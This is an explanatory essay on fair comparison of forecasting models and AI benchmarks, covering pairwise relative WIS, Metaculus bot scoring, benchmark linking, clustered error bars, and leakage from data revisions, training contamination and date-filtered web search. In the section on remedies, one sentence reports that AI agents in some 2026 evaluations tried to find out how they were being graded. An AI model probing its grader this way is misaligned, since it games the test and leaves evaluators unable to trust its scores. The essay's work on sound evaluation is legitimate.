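NFIDD's *Evaluating real-world outbreak forecasts*, a session from a training course, shows how badly differences in task can distort a ranking. It covers 19 models that forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions for the US hub between November 2024 and July 2025. Their average weighted interval scores (WIS), where lower is better, ranged from 7.6 to 1,315. The highest score belonged to a Metaculus entry that covered only the national total, where counts and errors are far larger than in any state. The lowest belonged to a CDC model that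 entered in only 11 of the 33 weeks. Once the scores were adjusted for what each model had forecast, the Metaculus entry was only about 4% worse than the average model. The CDC model dropped from first place to fourth, and a Google entry that covered 12 weeks dropped from fifth to fifteenth.

Places with very low counts distort averages in favor of the models that cover them. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* excludes US territories from its overall averages because their weeks with few or no deaths were easy to forecast.

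### How relative WIS works

The hubs address this by comparing models in pairs, using only the targets that both forecast. Bracher (2020) proposed the method in a talk to the US hub, *Evaluating probabilistic COVID19 forecasts under partial missingness*. For each pair, the evaluator divides one model's mean WIS by the other's. With M models, the evaluator then takes the geometric mean of each model's M ratios, which is the M-th root of their product. Finally, the evaluator divides every result by the baseline's, so that the baseline scores 1 and models that beat it score below 1.

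Suppose lower scores are better and a season has equal numbers of easy and hard weeks. The baseline scores 10 in easy weeks and 40 in hard ones. Model A enters only the easy weeks and scores 9. Model B enters every week and scores 7 in easy weeks and 28 in hard ones. The raw averages are 9 for A and 17.5 for B, so A appears nearly twice as good, although B did better in every week that both entered.

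| | A | B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to A (easy weeks only) | 1 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Ratio to B | 1.29 | 1 | 1.43 |
| Ratio to the baseline | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 1.05 | 0.82 | 1.17 |
| Relative WIS | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 |

B does better on relative WIS, with 30% less error than the baseline, while A has 10% less. The calculation has to include each model's ratio to itself, which is always 1. Leaving it out would give relative WIS values of 0.85 for A and 0.59 for B, instead of 0.9 and 0.7.

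Here, dividing each model's score by the baseline's on the weeks it entered would have given the same answer. Comparisons with the other models matter when the baseline is harder to beat in some weeks than in others. A baseline that repeats last week's value, for example, does very well when nothing changes. Suppose A enters only the easy weeks, when A, B and the baseline all score 10, and in the hard weeks B scores 20 and the baseline 40. A matched B, which beats the baseline over the whole season, so the full procedure gives A a relative WIS of 0.84 instead of the 1 it would get from comparison with the baseline alone.

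That credit is partly a guess, since A never faced a hard week. It also affects B, whose relative WIS is 0.71 even though its average error was exactly 0.60 times the baseline's on identical targets. One entrant's record can therefore change another's score. Bracher checked how much this mattered for 12 models over 15 weeks in 2020. In a direct comparison, the baseline's error was 1.96 times the hub ensemble's, and the ratio calculated from the final scores was 1.94. The two figures for one Johns Hopkins model were further apart, at 2.31 and 2.59.

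### Missing forecasts and entry thresholds

Bracher's method assumes that whether a forecast is missing is unrelated to how good it would have been. NFIDD lists some harmless reasons for a missing forecast, such as illness or a delayed data release, but also reports that teams sometimes hold back a forecast they dislike. Others skip a week because their program fails to reach an answer, which tends to happen when the outbreak is hard to predict. Pairwise comparison corrects for weeks that are hard for everyone, but not for a team leaving out the weeks in which its own model would have done worst.

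The comparison also needs enough shared targets. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) advises comparing only models that supplied at least half of the possible forecasts. *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) applied the same threshold to combined forecasts from the European hub. The 60% rule in the US deaths evaluation works out at 47 weeks, so any two models share at least 15 weeks.

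Such thresholds remove specialists. When NFIDD required 60% of the possible predictions, only 11 of the 19 models qualified. The two models with the best relative scores, 0.66 and 0.70, were excluded, which left the hub's ensemble in first place. One of them had forecast only two of the four horizons, for 19 weeks. It may have been the best model for that narrower task, but a table of qualifying models would not show that. The evaluation of the death forecasts acknowledges that its criteria may have excluded valuable approaches, though the rankings of the remaining models changed little under other thresholds.

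Organisers can keep the threshold for the main ranking and publish separate tables for specialists. For instance, an AI model built for chemistry should have its chemistry results counted even if it hasn't attempted a history test.

### How stable the ranks were

Adjusting for missing forecasts makes an average fair, but the average may still be a poor predictor of who will do best next time. In the deaths evaluation, 17 of the 26 submitted models beat the baseline overall. Relative WIS ranged from 0.63 for the best model to 3.17 for the worst.

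The evaluators also ranked the models separately on every combination of place, week and horizon, about 17,000 in all. They converted each rank to a scale from 0 for the worst forecast to 1 for the best:

standardised rank = 1 − (rank − 1) ÷ (number of models − 1)

Every model, including those that did worse than the baseline overall, was the best on at least some targets. Two models, JHUAPL-Bucky and PSI-DRAFT, were often in the top quarter and often in the bottom quarter. Both frequently gave prediction ranges that were too narrow. An overconfident team can therefore rank first on many targets without being reliable.

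Counting ranks can also hide large errors. The model with a relative WIS of 3.17 placed eighth of 28 when models were ordered by how rarely they ranked near the bottom. A few very large misses would explain both results. A health department that could tolerate an occasional wild forecast might have liked this model, but one that had to act on every forecast would have been right to avoid it.

Rankings also changed between phases of the pandemic. The evaluators split the 79 weeks into four phases, and only the hub's ensemble and UMass-MechBayes ranked in the top three in at least three of them. Rankings depended on the scoring scale too. In the 2024–25 data, a Carnegie Mellon model ranked eighth of 11 on raw admissions and third on a log scale.

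### Why small differences are hard to establish

A model's errors tend to coincide in places hit by the same wave, so thousands of forecasts can provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. Standard significance tests treat each error as independent. Bosse and colleagues warn that using these tests will produce false findings of differences between models. They suggest averaging all of a model's scores from the same date before testing.

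Bracher's test works on the same principle. It randomly swaps two models' scores, keeping all forecasts from the same date together, and counts how often the shuffled scores differ by at least as much as the real ones. For the 15 weeks in 2020, each model had up to about 3,000 forecasts but only 15 blocks to swap. The two best individual models had relative scores of 0.63 and 0.72, but the test gave a p-value of 0.27, meaning that a difference at least that large would appear in about a quarter of random shuffles.

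Even fifteen may be too high a count, because neighbouring weeks belong to the same wave. By the end of the deaths evaluation, the two best individual models scored 0.63 and 0.64, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between either of them and a model that scored 1.37 is much less likely to be chance.

### Summed scores at Metaculus

Metaculus uses a peer score to compare AI forecasting bots that answer different numbers of questions. The peer score compares a bot's log score on a question with the other bots' log scores on it. Peer scores on each question add up to zero, so a positive score means the bot did better than average. The comparison adjusts for difficulty because a hard question lowers every bot's log score.

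In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Metaculus ranked them by the sum of their peer scores rather than the average. These were the top ten:

| Rank | Bot | Sum | Average | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GreeneiBot2 | 5,442 | 18.9 | 15.2 to 22.6 |
| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 5,293 | 18.3 | 13.5 to 23.0 |
| 3 | SynapseSeer | 4,993 | 16.9 | 12.3 to 21.5 |
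| 4 | manticAI | 4,690 | 16.0 | 11.7 to 20.3 |
| 5 | Preseen-Chestnut | 4,162 | 18.3 | 11.9 to 24.6 |
| 6 | cassi | 4,093 | 14.2 | 10.3 to 18.1 |
| 7 | pgodzinai | 4,002 | 13.5 | 9.4 to 17.6 |
| 8 | CumulativeBot | 3,942 | 16.0 | 11.2 to 20.9 |
| 9 | mmBot | 3,816 | 13.2 | 9.2 to 17.2 |
| 10 | jonahSingerbot | 3,750 | 13.9 | 9.2 to 18.6 |

Preseen-Chestnut's average was marginally higher than Preseen-Atlas's, but it came fifth because it answered about 228 questions to Preseen-Atlas's 290. Both futuresearch and winstonBot had top-five averages, but futuresearch came 41st with 51 questions and winstonBot came 21st with 137. Metaculus notes that bots with few forecasts may simply have been lucky, and uses the sum of scores to encourage them to answer more.

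The sum therefore measures participation as well as skill. A skipped question adds nothing, the same as an average performance, so a strong bot loses points by skipping and a bot likely to score below average does better to skip. The sum suits a tournament with prizes, but someone choosing a bot to use would learn more from the average score and its interval.

The order of the top ten is very uncertain, because all ten intervals include an average of 16. But overlap alone doesn't prove that two bots are equally good, since luck on a question that both answered may affect them in similar ways. Comparing two bots question by question can reveal a difference that their separate intervals don't show.

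Peer scores also depend on who else enters. Metaculus scored its own 65 bots, which shared a prompt, only against each other, and the best averaged 11.3. That score is not comparable to GreeneiBot2's 18.9 because the two bots faced different opponents. In the tournament with all 173 bots, the same Metaculus bot finished outside the top ten.

### Linking benchmarks through shared models

AI benchmarks have more gaps than any forecast hub. Developers stop running old tests once models get nearly everything right, and weak models score close to zero on the newest ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fills only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their method, which Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index, gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same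 scale:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

Models that took several benchmarks let us compare models that took different ones. Suppose model X scores 73% on an old test and model Y scores 50% on a new one, and neither took the other's test. Model Z took both and scored 50% on the old test and 27% on the new one. If both slopes are 1, Z's results imply that the new test is one unit harder than the old one. X's ability is one unit above the old test's difficulty, and Y's ability equals the new test's difficulty, so X and Y are equally capable despite the 23-point difference in their scores.

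Unlike relative WIS, this method can compare two models with no tests in common, but it assumes that the curve has the right shape and that one number can describe a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues found exceptions to the second assumption. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A developer whose models are strongest at coding would therefore look better if most of its published results came from coding tests. Epoch AI now also calculates versions of the index for particular domains. It keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from the relevant tests (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*).

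The current index uses 41 benchmarks. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near zero or 100% give little idea of how far the model is from the benchmark's level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two.

Those intervals matter most at the top of the table. In 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models lay within about 0.2 units of each other on their original scale, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year. The top ten therefore spanned less than five months of progress. Difficulty estimates were also least certain for the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet scored well on them.

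### Error bars for related questions

Even when two models take the same test, its questions are only a sample of those the organisers could have asked. The usual standard error for a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. A model that gets 70% of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95% interval of about 67% to 73%.

That formula assumes the questions are independent. Suppose the test has 100 passages with ten questions each, and the model always gets either all ten questions on a passage right or all ten wrong. The test then gives 100 independent results instead of 1,000. The standard error rises to 4.6 points, and the interval widens to about 61% to 79%.

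Real questions usually fall between those extremes, and a clustered standard error accounts for where they fall. For each passage, the evaluator adds up the differences between the model's marks and its overall average, then squares the total. This square is larger when the differences go in the same direction than when they cancel out. The evaluator then adds the squares for all the passages, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions.

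*evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, credits Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) with working out these methods for AI tests. It reports that clustered errors can be more than three times as large as those developers usually publish. Repeated runs also form clusters, so asking a model the same 100 questions ten times doesn't produce 1,000 independent results. Models often choose their words partly at random, so one model's score can differ between two runs by more than the published gap between two models.

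Comparing models question by question can recover some of the lost precision. Suppose two models score 70% and 72% on the same 1,000 independent questions. If we treat the scores as separate samples, the two-point difference has a margin of error of about plus or minus four points. If the models got the same result on 940 questions and the better one won 40 of the remaining 60, the margin falls to about 1.5 points, which is smaller than the difference between them. Organisers can only do this calculation if they keep each model's result on every question.

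The clusters are less obvious among questions about real events. Several questions might depend on the same election or the same company's results. In its 2025 tournaments, Metaculus gave some questions less weight because their outcomes might be correlated. This weighting limits how much a bot can gain from one lucky judgement.

### What could serve as a baseline

A baseline is most useful if it attempts every task, since it then has tasks in common with every entrant. Random guessing is the simplest baseline for an AI test. On questions with four options it scores 25% on average. A model must beat that score to show any ability, but the baseline doesn't help distinguish competent models from each other.

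A better reference would be a named older model that the organisers run on every new set of questions, with the same prompt, tools and computing budget each time. If its score falls, the questions have probably become harder. Metaculus has done roughly this with an old bot in its tournaments. The bot, built on GPT-4o, came 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024 and 82nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, which suggests that its competitors improved. But the underlying model changed slightly during that time, and so did the bot's prompt and news source. Using a model with downloadable weights would prevent changes to the model itself, because the organisers could keep an exact copy.

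In competitions to forecast AI test results, a baseline that repeats the previous AI model's score would be easy to beat over a year, because AI scores tend to rise. It would be harder to beat over shorter periods. In the deaths evaluation, 11 forecasting models had a lower average WIS than the baseline one week ahead, compared with 19 at four weeks. For forecasts a year ahead, organisers could use a straight line through recent results as the baseline, with a range based on the distance between past scores and the line.

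The choice of baseline can make a failure look like a success. The 2024–25 COVID-19 data included both the hub's usual baseline and a simple model that used the average for the time of year. This seasonal model came last because COVID-19 wasn't very seasonal. MOBS-GLEAM, a detailed simulation, had about 24% more error than the usual baseline but 45% less than the seasonal model.

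## Information that reaches entrants before the test

A comparison with a baseline or a rival is fair only if both sides had the same information. In a live hub, every team faces the same deadline and nobody knows what will happen next. Researchers who test a forecasting method on a past season, or a language model on past events, have to exclude information that wouldn't have been available when the forecast was supposedly made. Any such information that reaches the entrant is called leakage, and it gives the entrant an advantage.

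### How revised data give away the answer

Health agencies publish counts before all reports are in and correct them for weeks afterwards, as hospitals report late, laboratories clear backlogs and officials reclassify cases. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme example from 24 November 2020, when Poland added 22,000 cases from previous weeks to its record.

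Suppose a state reports 80 hospital admissions for the latest week and later corrects the figure to 120. The next week's final count is 130. A live forecaster who repeats the latest figure predicts 80 and is off by 50. A researcher who tests the same rule a year later, on the corrected data, predicts 120 and is off by 10. The error is 80% smaller only because the researcher used a correction that the live forecaster didn't have.

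In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) ran simple models of US case rates in 2020 on the data available on each forecast date, known as vintage data, and again on the final data. The final data made the models look up to 10% better. Two indicators drawn from medical insurance claims seemed about equally useful on final data, but one did better on vintage data because late claims altered it less. Organisers therefore can't correct for leakage by subtracting the same amount from every score.

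*Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, for example, openly used final data to see how models would perform with no reporting problems. That is a reasonable way to find the most a data source could contribute, but the scores aren't comparable with those of teams that forecast live. Delays matter as well as corrections. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* gives the example of an indicator that runs two weeks ahead of an epidemic but takes a week to reach the authorities, leaving only one week of warning.

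Coping with unreliable data is also part of a forecaster's skill. Two teams based in Poland allowed for the 22,000 late cases in their models, while the other teams did not. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* describes software that uses past corrections to estimate what today's count will eventually become. A test on final data does not measure this skill, so it favours methods that would fail to account for revisions in practice.

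### Google's retrospective COVID-19 forecasts

The clearest evidence of how much revisions can matter comes from a dispute over an earlier version of the AI system that Google entered in the live hubs in 2025–26. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduced that version, a program-writing system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA).

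One of ERA's six test problems was to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, ERA selected a model by its performance over the previous six weeks, then forecast the current week and the next three. ERA's average WIS was 25.9, an 11% improvement on the 29.1 scored by the CDC ensemble, which had long been the leading benchmark.

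Aygün and colleagues called this a "rigorous retrospective study", but it used data available on 1 May 2025, whereas the teams behind the CDC ensemble had worked each week from the figures hospitals had reported up to that point. Aygün and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored this difference, but attribute the improvement to better prediction.

In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) reanalysed the results using materials shared by the Google team. They grouped all 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the last figure available on forecast day later changed.

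| Later change in the last figure | Share of state-weeks | Google's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

Google's forecasts had 31% less error than the ensemble's where the live figure was badly wrong, and the two were equally accurate where it was nearly right.

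Nine of the 1,430 state-weeks, those with the biggest corrections, accounted for about a fifth of Google's improvement over the ensemble. Google's mean WIS in those nine was 88 and the ensemble's was 189, a total difference of about 900 points. The improvement across all state-weeks averaged 3.2 points, or about 4,600 in total. A single forecast date, 28 December 2024, accounted for 28% of the improvement. Holiday figures are especially prone to correction.

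Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains nearly all of the improvement. Their table supports most of that conclusion but leaves some doubt. Google's forecasts were 8% better even where the last figure changed by only 1% to 5%. Places with large corrections may also be harder to forecast for other reasons, in which case a better method might have gained most there anyway. But when Bracher and Funk grouped the cases by the number of admissions added or removed, the improvement was only 2% across all cases with a change of ten or fewer. Rerunning ERA on the data as they stood each week would show how much of the gain was real.

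The same doubt applies to other results in the paper. Aygün and colleagues had ERA imitate eight of the hub's models from brief public descriptions, and six of the imitations beat the originals. The original teams had submitted their forecasts live, so the imitations probably had better data.

Automated search may also make this kind of leakage worse. ERA chose programs by their scores on recent weeks, and in final data the latest count is always reliable. The selection process would not have favored programs that rely less on the latest count, even though such caution is valuable in a live forecast.

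Bracher and Funk promised to add a link to any reply from the Google team, but their manuscript lists none so far. They describe matching the ensemble as impressive in itself.

### The same approach in a live season

Google then tested a revised system in real time, which made this leakage impossible. It submitted weekly forecasts to the influenza hub from November 2025 and later joined the hubs for COVID-19 and RSV. CDC listed Google's model among the contributors to the February 2026 influenza forecasts. According to Martinson and colleagues, the system's combined forecast consistently matched or outperformed the hub ensembles for all three diseases. Bracher and Funk call this convincing real-time performance.

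Nicholas Reich, a co-author of the study, leads the University of Massachusetts laboratory that helped found the COVID-19 hub. Reich also runs the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19, and Google Research names Reich as a consultant on the project. These roles would be a serious conflict of interest in many competitions, but the hub's archive offers some protection here because the forecasts were public before the outcomes and anyone can recompute the scores. The RSV result was harder to check at first because RSV still had no public leaderboard in April 2026, and Google Research relied on its own analysis.

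The live results don't confirm the earlier 11% figure. The new system combined many machine-written models, whereas the old one selected one model at a time. The leaderboards also ranked forecasts on a log scale, and Bracher and Funk note that models' relative performance varies greatly over time. The live season is good evidence about the revised system but little evidence of how the original would have done in the winter of 2024–25.

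### Archived data and fixed plans

Researchers who can't wait for a live season can try to reconstruct the data as they stood on the forecast date. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a database that records when the events behind each figure happened and when the figure was issued, and keeps every version of a figure that is revised. A researcher testing a forecast dated 28 September 2020 can therefore request only the data issued by that day.

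A retrospective test can use the figures available on a past date only if someone saved them at the time, and many data sources have no accessible record of their corrections. McDonald and colleagues had to use final values for their indicator based on Google searches because Google began publishing it only in September 2020, partway through the period they studied.

Restricting a model to archived data also doesn't stop its designer from knowing what happened later. Someone designing a model in 2026 knows when the winter wave of 2020 came, and may unintentionally favour methods that suit it. The organisers of the German and Polish hub warn that retrospective studies retain some benefit of hindsight even when they imitate live conditions.

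Forecasting models pretrained on large datasets add another risk, because those datasets may include the figures the models have to predict. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) treats this as part of the same problem as data revision. It argues for an explicit audit of what information was available to each model, though it offers no evidence that any version of Chronos, a widely used model of this type, was trained on the test data.

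Organisers can have hindsight too, if they choose how to score a competition after seeing the results. The German and Polish hub prevented this by depositing its evaluation plan in a public registry on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts. Under the plan, the main ensemble was the median of the submitted forecasts. For cases one week ahead, the median was the best of three ways of combining the forecasts in Germany and the worst in Poland. Without a plan, the organisers could have highlighted a different method for each country.

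These measures solve different problems. A dated submission stops an entrant from changing a forecast after the event. A data archive gives later entrants the same figures as the original teams, and a registered plan stops organisers from changing the evaluation criteria later. To ensure that nobody knows the outcome, entrants must forecast before it exists.

### Language models that remember the outcome

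In AI testing, leakage often takes the form of contamination. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) report that every major language model they had tried showed detailed knowledge of standard test datasets from Kaggle, a platform for AI competitions.

The problem also affects tests of forecasting. Waiting for events can take months, so researchers often run a backtest, in which a model forecasts, as if from a past date, events whose outcomes are already known. The model's training data may include those outcomes, and telling it to ignore later events doesn't solve this. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), language models can't reliably identify which of their information comes from after a given date. The paper proposes splitting a model's reasoning into separate claims and keeping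 only those that a program can trace to an earlier date.

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, represent partial memory as a pull towards the truth:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and w is the share of the leaked signal that the model uses. Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance without the leak, and the event happened. Its Brier score, or squared error, would be 0.6² = 0.36. If w is 0.5, the forecast rises to 70% and the Brier score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. Even if w is only 0.3, the score falls by 51%.

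Leakage matters most for surprising events that the training data covered well. If a model would have given an event a 95% chance without leakage, and the event happened, leakage could reduce its squared error by only 0.0025. Similarly, the advantage of Google's retrospective forecasts was largest where the final figures differed most from those the live teams had seen.

### Why a simple before-and-after check fails

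The usual test for memorised outcomes compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. If the model does better on events before the cutoff, researchers suspect leakage. Zhang and Stadie made this kind of comparison for five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. None could have memorised the answers, yet four of the five did significantly better on the older questions, so the test would have wrongly suggested leakage.

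The likely reason is that training data is more informative about the world near the cutoff than about the world a year later. A model trained on data through January can predict who will hold office in March more accurately than who will hold it in December. Using this information is legitimate, but it produces the same pattern as leakage.

Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate leakage from forecasting skill. Suppose a model's average Brier score on events before its training cutoff is 0.15. Its score without leakage could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible. Leakage could therefore have improved the score by anywhere from 0 to 0.85, and asking more questions doesn't narrow that range.

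A second model can help estimate how much leaked outcomes lowered a suspect model's error on questions from before its training cutoff. This works only if the second model couldn't have seen the outcomes and its knowledge fades with time in the same way. Suppose the suspect model's error rises from 0.12 before its cutoff to 0.20 afterwards, while the clean model's error on the same questions rises from 0.17 to 0.20. The clean model's increase of 0.03 estimates the ordinary effect of time. The remaining 0.05 of the suspect model's increase is the estimated effect of leakage, so its estimated error before the cutoff without leakage is 0.17.

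Researchers who know a model's exact training cutoff can also check whether its error jumps suddenly at that date. A jump points to leakage, because memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff while general knowledge should fade gradually.

Zhang and Stadie checked their methods by planting leaked information in one of a pair of otherwise matching models. The methods detected the leakage, tracked its size and found none on clean questions. On leading commercial models, they found one sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that would have looked suspect under the simple check. Those five models may still have had some leakage, because the methods can miss small effects. News reports may also make an outcome obvious before it is official, which makes the jump less sharp.

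### Questions that reveal their own answers

A model can infer the answers to some backtest questions without remembering the outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. A model that is tested in 2025 and has the test date can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" couldn't have been confirmed yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, were trivial for similar reasons.

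Questions written from news reports after the event can also give away their answers, because news covers what happened far more than what didn't. One dataset asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, a question nobody would have thought to ask in October. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

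Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. That rule would exclude the question about the Queen. It leaves fewer questions, and it doesn't help with those that only hindsight could have suggested.

### Search results from the future

Many AI forecasting systems search the web. In a backtest, researchers usually set the search engine's date filter to exclude pages from after the forecast date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested those filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google and nearly as many from DuckDuckGo, then had a language model grade how much each page revealed.

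| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

The leaks happened in several ways. For a question on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter let through a missile database dated 2017 that had later entries, and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Other pages had the wrong date for their last update. A page could also reveal an answer by omission. For example, a timeline of US–Iran conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war suggested that there hadn't been one.

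El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts, using 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. Without any search results, the language model gpt-oss-120b had an average Brier score of 0.244, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. It scored 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. A researcher could easily have mistaken that improvement for evidence that search helps, even though the clean pages made almost no difference.

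The effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller, since these questions were chosen because the answer had leaked. The same language model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages in the same way both times. Human reviewers agreed with its exact grade for about 76% of a sample. Even so, leaks are common enough to cast doubt on any backtest that relies on these filters. They also become more common as questions age. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

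Removing pages with later information doesn't fully solve the problem, because the search engine's ranking of the remaining pages reflects what people have learned since and hints at what would matter later. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a filter for pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

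*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable test environments for forecasting systems, instructs the language model that writes its search terms not to search for the outcome. If a question asks about an interest rate decision, for example, the model must not search for the announcement of that decision. This should reduce direct leaks, but a search that follows this rule can still return a page that has since been updated.

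### Copying market prices

A forecaster can also do well by copying someone else's prediction. In some versions of its test, ForecastBench gives models the current market forecast for questions taken from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers as reporting that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the market forecasts it received. The model repeated the exact market figure on 26 of 122 questions, and its answers differed from the market by a median of half a percentage point. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human experts, so it has an interest in criticising AI forecasters, but these figures come from the benchmark's own team.

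Entrants can improve their scores by copying market forecasts, because markets are fairly accurate. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), the best models in ForecastBench's early results had Brier scores of about 0.122 with access to the market forecasts and 0.136 without. They might have done even better by copying the forecasts more closely. In the original *ForecastBench* results, GPT-4o scored 0.085 on market questions when it was given the market forecast. A mechanical entry that appears to have just repeated the market forecast scored 0.059, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.062.

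Unlike a leaked outcome, a market price is available to everyone on the day of the forecast. Using it is sensible for anyone who only wants an accurate answer. Copying the price becomes a problem when organisers treat the model's score as evidence of independent judgement, or compare the model with the crowd it copied. Withholding the price isn't enough to prevent copying, since Paleka and colleagues point out that models can find human forecasts through search or in their training data.

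Organisers can instead score the improvement on the market, as Zhang and Stadie do with crowd forecasts:

improvement = (market forecast − outcome)² − (model's forecast − outcome)²

A model that copies the market always scores zero. If the market puts the probability of an event at 60% and the model puts it at 70%, the model gains 0.07 if the event happens and loses 0.13 if it doesn't. The model scores above zero on average only if there are good grounds for its departures from the market. Forecast hubs could similarly score teams against the previous week's ensemble, since any team can see it.

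### What each remedy stops and costs

No single remedy deals with every leak, and the most reliable ones are slow.

| Remedy | What it stops | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written after the training cutoff | Memorised answers | Later training data, and search results if the answer is already public | Organisers must keep writing new questions |
| Private test set | Published questions and answers entering training data | Questions sent to a developer's servers | Outsiders can't check the results |
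| Saved copies of web pages | Pages updated after the forecast date | Memorised outcomes | Someone must save the pages in time |
| Events that haven't happened yet | All knowledge of the outcome | Copied forecasts | Results take weeks, months or years |

The first remedy depends on the model's stated cutoff, which may be unreliable. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When a prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. The answer may have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a possible visit. Developers can also add recent facts through a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, as long as the developer doesn't update the model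 or its instructions afterwards.

Private test sets protect against public copying, but organisers have to trust anyone who handles the questions. Private sets also don't stop a developer from privately testing many variants and publishing the best result. FACTS Grounding, which tests whether models' answers stick to a supplied document, uses a compromise described by Sculley and colleagues. It publishes half of its questions and keeps the rest private. If a model does much better on the public half, its developer may have trained on those questions, intentionally or not. AI agents in some 2026 evaluations tried to find out how they were being graded, so organisers need to protect the scoring system as well as the questions.

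Saved web pages let researchers repeat a forecasting test quickly without exposing the system being tested to today's internet. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using saved pages but didn't test how well they work. They describe one search system that returns only pages saved before the outcome but still ranks them using today's Google search, so the order of the results can hint at what happened later.

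### Are competitions the gold standard?

Sculley and colleagues argue that AI competitions offer the best protection against leakage, and that researchers should treat them as the standard of rigour. They propose counting a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model over the internet. A fixed set of questions would soon count as leaked under that rule, but they argue that a competition avoids this problem because thousands of teams attempt a new task at the same time, before anyone could learn the answers.

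Some competitions go further and score entries against answers that don't exist at the deadline. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published laboratory findings. The Konwinski Prize freezes AI coding systems for three months, then tests them on software problems that people reported in the meantime. In other competitions, such as the AI Mathematical Olympiad, experts write new problems for each contest.

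Researchers at Kaggle wrote the paper, and they have a stake in its conclusion because Kaggle, which Google owns, runs such competitions. Their own examples show that a competition can leak badly. In a contest to find signs of alien technology in radio signals, the organisers had processed the files in order of the correct answer, so entrants could read the answer off the timestamps. The artificial signals also differed from the real background in numerical precision, which revealed the answer too. In an earthquake contest, a research paper had already described the test data, and a few teams found that paper and used it.

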